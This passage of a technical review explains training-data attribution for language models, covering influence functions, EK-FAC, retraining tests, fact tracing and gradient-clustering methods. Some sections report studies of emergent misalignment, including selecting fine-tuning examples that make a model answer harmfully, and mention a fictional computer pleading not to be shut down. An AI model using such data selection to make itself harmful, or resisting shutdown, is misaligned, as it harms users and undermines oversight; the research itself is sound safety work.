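Supervised attribution avoids much of this problem because researchers choose how often the behaviour appears in the data. In Joad and colleagues' balanced prompt sets, for example, refusal is relevant to half of the prompts, however rare it is in ordinary text. Training an SAE on data where a behaviour is more common, such as chat data for refusal, has some of the same benefit, but only if someone already suspects the behaviour.

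## Tracing a named behaviour to training examples

Once researchers have a query, such as the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown", they can look for the training documents that raised it. Influence functions estimate each document's effect without retraining the model. The estimates depend on assumptions that large networks violate, so much of the recent work tests whether these estimates rank documents correctly.

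### Deriving the influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The derivation here follows Grosse and colleagues. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on document z for a model with weights θ. Training on N documents minimises the average loss

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i L(z_i, θ).

Now give one document, z_m, a little extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the weights that minimise J(θ) + ε L(z_m, θ). Setting ε to 1/N adds a second copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N deletes the document. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

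∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z_m, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z_m, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ).

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of J. It measures the curvature of the loss, or how strongly the training data as a whole resist a movement of the weights in each direction. The last step goes from the weights to the query. If f(θ) is the measured quantity, such as the log-probability of "Seattle", the chain rule gives

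I(z_m) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ).

The score I(z_m) combines the query gradient, the inverse curvature matrix and the training gradient. A positive score means that giving the document more weight would raise f. Deleting the document should change f by about −I(z_m)/N.

### A model with two parameters

A simple example is a model with two parameters, a and b, which estimate the weight of a cat and the weight of a dog. The training data contain eight cats and two dogs, and the loss on each animal is half the squared error. Training therefore sets a to the average weight of the cats and b to the average weight of the dogs. The query is f = a + b, the predicted weight of one cat and one dog together, so the query gradient is (1, 1).

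One of the cats is 2 kg heavier than the average cat, which makes its training gradient (−2, 0). One of the dogs is 1 kg heavier than the average dog, so its gradient is (0, −1). Eight of the ten examples constrain a and two constrain b, so H has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The cat's influence is 2/0.8 = 2.5 and the dog's is 1/0.2 = 5.

| Deleted example | Score without the curvature matrix | Predicted change in f | Actual change after refitting |
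|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cat | 2 | −0.25 kg | −0.29 kg |
| Heavy dog | 1 | −0.50 kg | −1.00 kg |

Without the curvature matrix, the cat would rank first. Including it correctly ranks the dog first, because only one other example constrains b. The estimated size of the dog's effect is still off by half, because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight, and deleting one of two dogs is a much larger change.

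Influence measures what would change if one training example were removed and all the others kept. A cat of exactly average weight has a gradient of zero and so no influence, even though the model learned from it.

### Approximating the curvature of a large model

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single, well-defined minimum. Neural networks usually have many equally good solutions, and training normally stops before reaching any of them. H may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Grosse and colleagues replace H with a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, and add a small constant to the diagonal so that an inverse always exists.

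As a result, the score approximates the effect of a short further optimisation, rather than full retraining. This optimisation favours the document while penalising any move away from the model's current weights and outputs. Grosse and colleagues tested their scores against this target but left open how well it matches real training. They expect the scores to miss large reorganisations of the model, such as the formation of a complex circuit.

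The matrix is also far too big to compute. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its curvature matrix alone has 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues use, shrinks the problem in stages:

1. It treats each layer separately and ignores interactions between layers.
2. Within a layer, the gradient at each token is the product of the layer's input and an error signal at its output. EK-FAC treats these as statistically independent, so it needs only one matrix for the inputs (1 million entries in the example) and one for the error signals (16 million).
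3. These small matrices define a set of axes in weight space. EK-FAC measures how much the gradients really vary along each axis, which corrects part of the error from assuming independence.

Without the last stage, the method is called K-FAC. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found that training sentences were ranked almost identically with and without this stage, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97.

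### The cost of each new query

EK-FAC fits the curvature only once per model. For each query, a researcher multiplies the query gradient by the inverse curvature and compares the result with the gradient of every candidate document, so Q queries and N documents require Q × N comparisons.

The training gradients don't depend on the query, so in principle one could compute them once and store them. But each is about as large as the set of weights it covers. Grosse and colleagues found that loading gradients from disk would be slower than recomputing them, and that computing them for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. They instead compressed the query gradients, held hundreds of them in memory and compared each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. Other methods store a short random projection of every training gradient. Both approaches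 reduce the work per comparison but not the number of comparisons, which is still 5 billion for a thousand queries over 5 million sentences.

A keyword search can cut N by selecting, for example, 10,000 documents that share words with the query. Grosse and colleagues tried this and warned that it misses cases where a model generalises from documents that share little wording with the query. Gradient atoms, by contrast, come from grouping the training gradients once, before anyone chooses a query.

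### Testing scores by retraining

The most direct way to test an attribution is to remove the top-ranked documents, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour weakens more than it does after removing the same number at random. Tail-patching, a proxy that needs less compute, briefly trains the finished model on the top documents and measures how much more likely the output becomes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) relies on tail-patching and checks it against retraining from scratch.

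The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole ranking, not just the top. *FrED* (2026) takes its definition from TRAK, an earlier attribution method. Researchers draw random subsets S_1, …, S_m of the training data and retrain the model on each. For a given query, the scores τ_i predict the output of the model trained on subset S_j as the sum

g(S_j) = Σ τ_i, over all documents i in S_j.

The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the outputs of the retrained models. A value of 1 means that the scores rank the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means they give no information about the order. The GPT-2 evaluation in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets, each with half of the training text. The same retrained models can be reused to evaluate different methods, which makes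 the test practical for small models.

*RL-IF* (2026) points out that the LDS assumes influences roughly add up. If either of two documents is enough to teach a fact, deleting one does nothing but deleting both removes the fact, and no pair of individual scores can represent that. Random subsets are also a weak test for rare facts, because when ten documents state a fact, a random half of the data leaves out all ten only about once in 1,000 draws.

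Even predicting the effect of leaving out one training example remains difficult. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that follow a training run step by step instead of using only the final weights. To measure the true effect of an example, they removed it from one update and replayed the rest of the run. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that carries momentum between steps and rescales each weight's update. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 on GPT-2, depending on the learning rate, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 on Llama 3.2 1B. Scores were less accurate at higher learning rates and for examples seen early in training.

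### Do top-ranked documents state the fact?

A document can rank highly for a factual query because it states the fact, shares wording with the query, or makes the answer more likely in some other way. Sindlinger and colleagues recount that, in early work on tracing facts, Akyürek and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on facts it didn't know and found that BM25, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare shared words, located the supporting examples better than a gradient-based influence method did. Chang and colleagues (2025) also found BM25 better than their own method, TrackStar, at retrieving text that entails a fact.

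*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, a supporting document appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. For reasoning questions, the influential documents often demonstrated a procedure, such as solving a similar problem with a formula or code, without necessarily containing the answer. The paper interprets this as evidence that models reason using procedural knowledge from pretraining. If so, a highly ranked document that never states the answer isn't necessarily a ranking mistake.

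None of these studies had first checked which documents the model's behaviour depended on. Sindlinger and colleagues checked this by training pairs of models. They took facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and removed every sentence that mentioned both entities, along with sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was fairly rare. They then trained one GPT-2-type model on the full corpus and another on what remained. They did this with two corpora, one of 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and one of 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

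Removing the sentences reduced accuracy surprisingly little. On facts with at least ten joint mentions in the corpus, it fell by 3.7 percentage points from 18.8% with the openly licensed text, and by 3.2 points from 20.5% with Wikipedia. With the openly licensed text, the full model had learned only 52 facts that the filtered model had not, and with Wikipedia only 261. Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on those facts, for which the removed sentences clearly mattered. To focus on the fact itself, they ranked sentences by their influence on the correct statement minus their influence on an incorrect one.

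At best, 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities in the openly licensed corpus, and 26% in Wikipedia. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, the top ten broke down as follows:

- 66% mentioned only one of the entities, such as Paris without France.
- 19% mentioned both. Even these need not state the fact, since a sentence can mention Paris and France without saying that one is the capital of the other.
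- 22% had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these also named one of the right entities, so this group overlaps with the others. Sindlinger and colleagues blame their practice of scaling all gradients to the same length, which favours very short texts.
- Some expressed the relation without the fact, either for another entity (4 to 9%) or with no entity at all (2 to 13%).

Most of the top-ranked sentences shared a name with the fact but did not state it. They may still have affected the output, because many mentions of Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a capital, and a model may name France's capital correctly partly for that reason. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't remove the single-entity sentences separately and retrain, so their test can't show how much of the model's success came from those sentences.

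Grammar was easier to trace. For sentences such as "There are few cars", where only some quantifiers are allowed after "there are", up to 86% of the top ten training sentences contained the same construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was 30%, while BM25 reached 100% by matching the pronoun. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant, since "The boy hurt his knee" is also an example of agreement between a noun and a pronoun. The models were small, and each was trained only once, so the percentages may not hold for larger models.

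Grosse and colleagues also found that a training sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. A document saying that Seattle is home to the Space Needle might therefore score close to zero for the Space Needle prompt, even though it states the fact.

### Why a supporting document can rank low

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, used invented facts so that they would know where the model had learned each one. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions that always return the same value, or made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. They varied the number of documents per fact and, for the functions, added distractors that copied the format of the test question but concerned a different function. They measured recall, which is the share of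 the N documents teaching a fact that appeared in the top N.

With one document per function, TRAK had a recall of about 0.9 and EK-FAC 0.70. With 50 documents per function, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. With distractors, TRAK's recall fell almost to zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well throughout, but the invented function names and rule attributes made the right documents easy to find by keyword.

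Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way methods add up a document's tokens. Only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, and the training loss gives those tokens little weight once the model has learned them. If p is the probability of the correct token, then

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)]).

The gradient of the ordinary loss on a token is the gradient of its negative log-odds multiplied by (1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. If p is 0.99, the loss gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. For a filler word with p at 0.5, it is half. The words that state a well-learned fact can therefore contribute less to the loss gradient than the words around them.

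Two changes follow from this diagnosis: using log-odds gradients, and scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with distractors, a simple gradient comparison had a recall of 0.01. Scoring by the top tokens alone raised it to 0.30, log-odds gradients alone raised it to 0.35, and both together raised it to 1.00. Across the whole benchmark, making both changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

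A method can have high recall even if its scores don't predict what deletion would do. When 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting one of them changes almost nothing, just as deleting an average cat does in the two-parameter model. A perfect leave-one-out score would be close to zero for all 50. A method can therefore have low recall because it correctly measures the effect of each single document, when the user wanted to know the effect of the group.

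That makes the retraining test on an older benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, more persuasive than the recall figures. Yu and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked documents as a group, retrained the model with eight random seeds and measured the drop in factual accuracy. When they deleted the most documents, using log-odds gradients increased the drop from 8 to 40 percentage points for TRAK. Using log-odds gradients and selecting the top tokens increased it from 7 to 23 points for the simple gradient comparison and from 30 to 46 for EK-FAC. Log-odds gradients accounted for most of the gain, and selecting the top tokens changed the result by at most six points. These rankings found documents that the model's answers depended on. But all the results come from fine-tuned models, and the invented facts had one-token answers, so they are weaker evidence about facts that a model learns during pretraining.

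### Replacing the single query

Influence functions also tend to select texts that match a query's wording, even when the user cares about something broader. When Grosse and colleagues tested a query about consenting to shutdown on an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" but were unrelated to the subject. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science fiction passage in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Larger models give more abstract matches, but a single output still contains much detail unrelated to the behaviour.

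Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the output with a direction v in the model's activations. The direction can come from a probe or an SAE feature. The measured quantity becomes v · a(x), the strength of that direction in the activation a(x) on a test prompt x, and the rest of the formula stays the same:

I_v(z) = −∇[v · a(x)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

A component found without labels can become the query for supervised attribution. But if its direction v also responds to something other than the named behaviour, the scores will rank training examples partly by that other thing.

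Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects. They used four datasets, each half benign and half bad. They ranked the examples, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, retrained the model and had a language model score its answers for "evil" or sycophancy. On all four datasets, removing examples ranked by Concept Influence changed the behaviour more than removing examples ranked by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on all of them. With insecure code, the full dataset gave an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, and the selected examples gave a score about ten times as high.

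The method is no faster than ordinary influence functions, taking 1,170 seconds on 1,000 examples compared with 1,161. A simplification called Vector Filter took 57 seconds, making it roughly 20 times faster. To derive it, Kowal and colleagues drop the curvature matrix, ignore how a weight change from training on one example affects activations on another, and leave out the comparison with what the model would have written itself. This leaves v · a(z), the strength of the direction v in the training example's activation.

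Vector Filter measures whether an example looks like the concept, not what training on it would do. It worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when they did not, as with maths solutions containing mistakes. On OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations, it gave the best result. Fine-tuning on the 5% of examples it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as the full dataset, 67, with an "evil" score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 38 for instruction following and 0.5 for "evil".

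Averaging over many outputs also avoids depending on a single one. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, had a language model rate how aligned each answer was, and built a query gradient from the contrast between better and worse answers to the same question. They then fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, using 12 combinations of random seeds for each filtering test.

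| 20% of examples removed | Rate of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Rated most harmful by WildGuard, a safety classifier | no significant change |
| Rated least harmful by WildGuard | about 47% |

All of the examples were bad advice, so a label of "bad" couldn't have separated them. Influence scores showed real differences among them, but these differences depended on the model. The scores worked best for filtering the training data of the model used to compute them.

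### When deleting influential examples does little

The bad-advice dataset is an easy case because every example teaches much the same thing. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a more ordinary fine-tuning dataset and studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer because nobody knows the answer or the question rests on a false premise. Abstention differs from safety refusal and from asking for missing input. One query was how long it would be before artificial intelligence took over the world.

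The rankings looked sensible. One example that should encourage abstention paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with the response that she was fictional. But when Luo and colleagues deleted the top-ranked 2.5% of examples or doubled their weight, then retrained four models, the effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Changing the strength of the reweighting didn't help.

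When Luo and colleagues took examples with high influence scores, kept the instructions and replaced the responses with abstentions, the models abstained more often. Replacing the responses with direct answers had the opposite effect. Both changes were larger than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples, and they saw the same contrast for safety refusal. An influence score can therefore identify examples where changing the response has a large effect, yet fail to predict the effect of changing an example's weight, which is what it was derived to predict. Deleting examples may not have had the predicted effect because the deletion removed only 2.5% of a varied dataset and the remaining examples taught the same behaviour.

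### Refusal as a weighted sum of features

Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution (SMDA) takes another approach to safety refusal. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, first build a simple model of how Llama 3.2 3B Instruct refuses, then measure how training examples change that simple model. They chose 75 of an SAE's 12,288 features, those whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. Then they fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights:

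W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY.

X holds the activations of the 75 features on several thousand prompts, Y holds the log-probability that the response starts with "I can't", and W holds each feature's weight. The method scores a training example by taking one gradient step on it and calculating how W changes. The change can come from X, if the model now represents the prompts differently, or from Y, if the model has become more or less likely to refuse.

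Breaking down a training example's effect by feature can reveal side effects that a single score would hide. Training the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, as one would hope. It also strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for religious and ethnic groups, and shifted a feature for copyright permission towards compliance.

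These are changes in the regression, however, and the regression describes the model's refusals only modestly well:

| Test prompts | Accuracy of the regression | Accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful prompts, balanced between refused and answered | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts | 69.6% | 68.0% |

On the mixed prompts, the regression on 75 features beats the simplest possible guess by only 1.6 points. It does better on the balanced set, but still misclassifies more than a third of the prompts. "I can't" covers only about 88% of the model's refusals.

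Habibi and colleagues then used SMDA to clean a fine-tuning set of 100 refusals and 100 helpful answers. SMDA flagged examples that mainly affected unintended features, people reviewed the flags, and the researchers retrained the model without the examples the reviewers rejected. Accuracy, as judged by a language model, rose from 79.5% with the full set to 84.0%, or nine more correct responses on 200 test prompts. Removal without human review raised accuracy by half a point, or one response.

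The model had scored 85.0% before any fine-tuning. Training on the full set raised the share of harmful prompts it refused from 74% to 97%, but also made it refuse many harmless ones. With the cleaned set, it refused fewer harmless prompts, though still more than before fine-tuning. The experiment did not test removing the same number of examples at random. The training sets also differed in their balance of refusals and helpful answers, so some of the gain may have come from that difference and not from SMDA's choice of examples.

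## Grouping training gradients to discover behaviours

An influence function compares the gradient of a query with the gradient of each training document. Without a query, researchers can still compare the training gradients with one another and group those that point in similar directions. If each group corresponds to something the model does, the groups form a list of behaviours that researchers did not have to specify in advance.

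### Why a shared mechanism should give similar gradients

Suppose a model takes one small training step of size η on example i, which moves its weights from θ to θ − ηg_i, where g_i is the gradient of that example's loss. To first order, the loss on another example j changes by

L_j(θ − ηg_i) − L_j(θ) ≈ −η g_i · g_j.

Training on one example therefore helps with another if their gradients point in similar directions, and makes no difference if they are perpendicular. If two examples depend on the same part of the network, training on either one should help with the other, since improving that part improves both predictions.

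For instance, a model might have four weights, two that it uses for addition and two for capital cities. Suppose its gradients are (2, 1, 0, 0) for "3 + 4 =", (4, 3, 0, 0) for "5 + 2 =" and (0, 0, 1, 2) for "The capital of France is". The two sums have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and each has a similarity of zero with the question about France. A gradient descent step on the first sum with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss on the second by about 0.11 and leaves the loss on the question about France unchanged.

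Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat extend this argument to a whole training set in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026). If a share p of the examples needs a computation that the model lacks, those examples push the weights with average strength s along the direction that builds it. The other examples contribute no systematic push, so one training step moves the weights about ηps along that direction. Learning a reusable computation should therefore show up as a direction that many gradients share.

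The reverse inference, from similar gradients to a shared mechanism, is less secure. In a linear layer, where a token's gradient is the product of the input x and the error signal δ, the dot product of two gradients is

(x_i · x_j)(δ_i · δ_j).

The error signal depends partly on which token the model should predict, so two predictions of the same token can have similar gradients even if the model reaches them in different ways. Gradient clustering may therefore group examples by their target token instead of by the mechanism the model uses to predict it.

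### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models learn many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. Their method for finding them, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), works on samples that each consist of one token and the text before it:

1. Compute the gradient g_i of the model's loss on each token.
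2. Scale every gradient to length one and compute the cosine similarity C_ij of each pair.
3. Convert the cosines to angular similarities, Ĉ_ij = 1 − arccos(C_ij)/π, which run from 0 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.
4. Apply spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links of different strengths and divides the samples into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

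QDG assigns each sample to exactly one cluster, so it assumes that the model uses only one skill to predict each token. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions "monogenic" and say this assumption is likely unrealistic. When they compared language models of different sizes, the loss on most individual tokens improved at several sizes instead of dropping once, which suggests that several skills contribute to most predictions.

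They tried to work around this by choosing easy tokens. They took 10,000 tokens from the test set of the Pile, a large collection of text. A small Pythia model, with 19 million parameters besides its embeddings, had given each of these tokens a probability above about 0.90. They excluded tokens that the model could copy from a repeated phrase earlier in the text. They also left out the gradients of the embedding layers, which may reflect the input and output tokens more than the computation between them. They set the number of clusters to 400.

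A token that the model predicts confidently has a small loss gradient, but scaling the gradient to length one corrects for that. By the log-odds formula in the previous section, a token's loss gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of its negative log-odds, however confident the model is.

Many, but not all, of the clusters had a coherent theme. One grouped tokens that continued a numbered sequence, where the correct answers were different numbers. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, as expected from the dot-product formula. Michaud and colleagues inspected these and found that the model usually predicted the token for a consistent reason. In a model trained on simple children's stories, for instance, one cluster held commas after phrases such as "One day" and another held "time" after "Once upon a". *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects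 that the discovered quanta often don't correspond to interpretable skills, citing Michaud and colleagues' own work. Nobody scored the clusters against a control, so it is hard to say how many have a real theme.

Michaud and colleagues also tested QDG on a problem where they knew the right answer. They trained a small network on 500 subtasks, each of which was to tell whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. Only one subtask applied to each input, so the one-skill assumption held exactly. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different ones. But on a logarithmic plot of cluster size against rank, QDG gave a slope of about −1.1 instead of the correct −1.4. For the language model, the slope was −1.24, while their theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this result only weakly supports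 the theory.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) studies a model learning to add, where predicting a digit may require two skills because the model must also carry a one from the column to the right. Clustering tokens by how their loss fell during training separated the digit positions reasonably well but missed carrying, because the total loss on each token mixed that signal with others. A method called POLCA first splits each token's change in loss between several directions in weight space, and clustering along those directions recovered carrying.

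### From clusters to circuits

QDG took a few hours to compare 10,000 samples on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of samples. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) scaled the approach to 100,000 samples. They compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. They also replaced spectral clustering with k-means, which assigns each sample to the nearest of k centres and so doesn't need a table of similarities between all pairs. Besides gradients, they tried clustering activations, SAE features and the estimated effects of features on the prediction.

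They then turned each cluster into a query. The samples in the cluster served as the dataset, and the measured quantity was the negative log-probability of the correct next token. For each SAE feature with activation a, they estimated the effect of setting the feature to zero from the gradient of that quantity m:

effect ≈ −a · ∂m/∂a.

In practice they averaged the gradient over several steps between zero and a, which was more accurate. The features with the largest effects, together with the connections between them, form a circuit. This last stage is supervised attribution, except that the behaviour comes from clustering.

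The circuits showed that clusters that looked like single behaviours could contain several mechanisms. In one cluster, the model predicted "to" before a verb. One set of features detected words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another detected objects that can come before it, as in "They asked us to". In a second cluster, the model continued numbered sequences using both general features for counting upwards and narrow ones that recognised a repeated pattern around a particular number, such as "Chapter 3 … Chapter". Marks and colleagues discovered thousands of clusters and circuits this way but describe evaluating them as an open problem.

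In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured how parts of a small Pythia model would respond if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the training data, then clustered tokens by those responses. They found 510 interpretable clusters, covering grammar, code and mathematical notation, and half of them matched SAE features. Agreement between two different methods makes the matching clusters less likely to be artefacts of either one, but it doesn't show that each cluster reflects a single mechanism.

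### Allowing several factors per example

Unlike gradient clustering, non-negative per-example Fisher factorization (NPEFF) allows a prediction to involve more than one skill. In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel (2026) object that gradient clustering can't assign an example to two groups, and that the gradient of a single answer's loss contains little information about the model's other candidate answers. Restricting the data to confident predictions avoids both problems but favours simple linguistic patterns.

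NPEFF represents each example x by its Fisher matrix, which averages over the answers y that the model might give, weighted by their probabilities:

F(x) = E_y[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ].

If δ is a small change to the weights, ½ δᵀF(x)δ approximates how far the model's probabilities on x will move, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. F(x) therefore records which changes to the weights matter for that example. NPEFF then looks for vectors h_1, …, h_C in weight space and coefficients W_ij that satisfy

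F(x_i) ≈ Σ_j W_ij h_j h_jᵀ, with every W_ij ≥ 0.

An example with large coefficients on two components depends on both. The full matrices would be far too big to store, so NPEFF uses compressed versions.

Matena and Raffel applied the method to SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, on four tasks. One component responded to questions about losing weight quickly, another to questions about the year someone died. Human evaluators saw a theme in the top examples of 78% of components on a topic-classification task and 90% on a trivia task. They saw one in only 3% and 1% of randomly chosen groups of examples.

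Matena and Raffel looked for components that combine with others by checking each component's top 16 examples. If all 16 have the same correct label but the model's predictions differ, the component probably tracks something relevant to the task that other factors can outweigh. The table compares NPEFF with gradient clustering, SAEs and G-NPEFF, a variant of NPEFF that takes less compute and uses only the gradient of the predicted answer.

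| Method | Sentiment (2 classes): same prediction | Sentiment: same label, mixed predictions | User intent (151 classes): same prediction | User intent: same label, mixed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 69.1% | 15.0% | 22.9% | 20.5% |
| G-NPEFF | 69.5% | 14.6% | 87.1% | 1.8% |
| Gradient clustering | 100.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| SAE | 10.2% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 6.3% |

Gradient clustering grouped the examples almost entirely by predicted answer. G-NPEFF had the same bias when there were many classes, so the bias comes partly from the single-answer gradient and not only from the clustering. NPEFF's advantage varied a lot, though. On topic classification, which has ten classes, only 1.9% of its components had a shared label and mixed predictions, compared with 1.0% for SAEs. The SAEs were also trained on only one activation per example from each task's own data, which is much less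 than researchers normally use.

Matena and Raffel then changed the weights along each component's vector. On average, the model's predictions moved 12 to 45 times as far on the component's top examples as on random ones, depending on the task, compared with 4 to 33 times for gradient clusters. Some of this selectivity is built in, because the method ranks examples by how strongly their Fisher matrices contain the vector, and the same matrices predict how far the outputs will move. The experiment shows that this prediction holds for real changes to the weights, but it doesn't test whether the theme a person sees in the top examples is the right description.

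Some components held information that the model's answers didn't show. On the sentiment task, SmolLM2 was right 63.8% of the time when asked directly and 91.6% of the time with six worked examples in the prompt. Matena and Raffel labelled each component "positive" or "negative" according to the labels of its top examples, then added up the components' coefficients to classify each review. This simple classifier reached 88.7% without worked examples. Someone studying only the model's outputs would probably have missed that it could already tell positive reviews from negative ones.

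These gains require more computation. For the intent task, computing one Fisher matrix took about 8 seconds on a single GPU, compared with 1.6 seconds for a gradient. Computing the matrices for all 23,700 examples comes to about 53 hours, although the factorization took only 11 minutes.

### The five steps of Gradient Atoms

In March 2026, Rosser applied sparse dictionary learning to the gradients of whole training documents. Like NPEFF, the method can assign several components to one example. *ELROND* (2026) similarly decomposes gradients from image generators, using principal component analysis or a TopK SAE, but it works within one prompt at a time to find visual attributes.

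Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B IT, a Google model already tuned to follow instructions, on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. These matrices modified the query and value calculations in the attention step of all 34 layers, for a total of 136 modules with 2.2 million trainable parameters. After fine-tuning, the method has five steps.

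**1. Extract the gradients.** For each document x_i, compute the gradient of its loss over all 2.2 million parameters:

g_i = ∇L(θ; x_i).

**2. Project and rescale.** EK-FAC provides a set of axes for each module m, the columns of Q_m, and the curvature λ_m along each axis. The method keeps the top 50 axes per module and divides by the square root of the curvature plus a small constant ε:

ĝ_i^(m) = Q_mᵀ g_i^(m) / √(λ_m + ε).

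Joining the 136 modules gives a vector with 6,800 entries. Rosser's reason for rescaling is that high-curvature directions would otherwise dominate the decomposition.

**3. Learn a sparse dictionary.** Scale each ĝ_i to length one and find atoms d_1, …, d_500 such that

ĝ_i ≈ Σ_j α_ij d_j,

with most of the coefficients α_ij equal to zero.

**4. Score coherence.** For each atom j, take the set S_j of the 20 documents on which it is most active and average the cosine similarity of their original gradients over all pairs:

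coherence(j) = (1 / (|S_j|(|S_j| − 1))) Σ_{a≠b} cos(g_a, g_b).

**5. Convert atoms back to weights.** Reverse the projection to get a direction v_j in the space of all 2.2 million parameters, then steer the model with

θ_new = θ ± αv_j.

The rescaling links the method closely to influence functions. Before step 3 scales the vectors to length one, the dot product of two documents' rescaled gradients is

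ĝ_i · ĝ_j = Σ_k g̃_ik g̃_jk / (λ_k + ε),

where g̃_ik is the entry of document i's gradient along axis k. Apart from the missing axes, this is the influence formula with one training document as the query for another. Gradient Atoms therefore looks for groups of documents that would have a large estimated influence on one another.

However, the missing axes could matter a lot. With 50 axes for about 16,000 parameters per module, the method keeps only the 0.3% of directions with the highest curvature. In the earlier model of cats and dogs, keeping only the top axis would have preserved the cats' weight and removed the dogs', although the dog had the larger influence. Inverting the curvature gives the most weight to directions that few examples constrain, which are the ones the projection is most likely to drop. Rosser acknowledges that the projection discards information and that 5,000 documents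 may not cover rare behaviours.

### What the 500 atoms contain

Only 5 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 had a coherence above 0.1. Rosser read the top 20 documents of the 50 most coherent atoms and described each one. The first five were:

| Description | Coherence | Documents on which the atom is active |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with one-word or numerical answers | 0.725 | 139 |
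| Correcting grammar and editing sentences | 0.672 | 110 |
| Yes/no or true/false questions | 0.647 | 156 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.643 | 124 |
| Sorting items into several categories | 0.614 | 176 |

Rosser concludes that atoms capture types of task rather than topics. Some tasks have more than one atom. For example, grammar correction has three and code has five. Bulleted and numbered lists have separate atoms. The descriptions seem plausible, but one person wrote them, with no random groups for comparison. Matena and Raffel did include that control.

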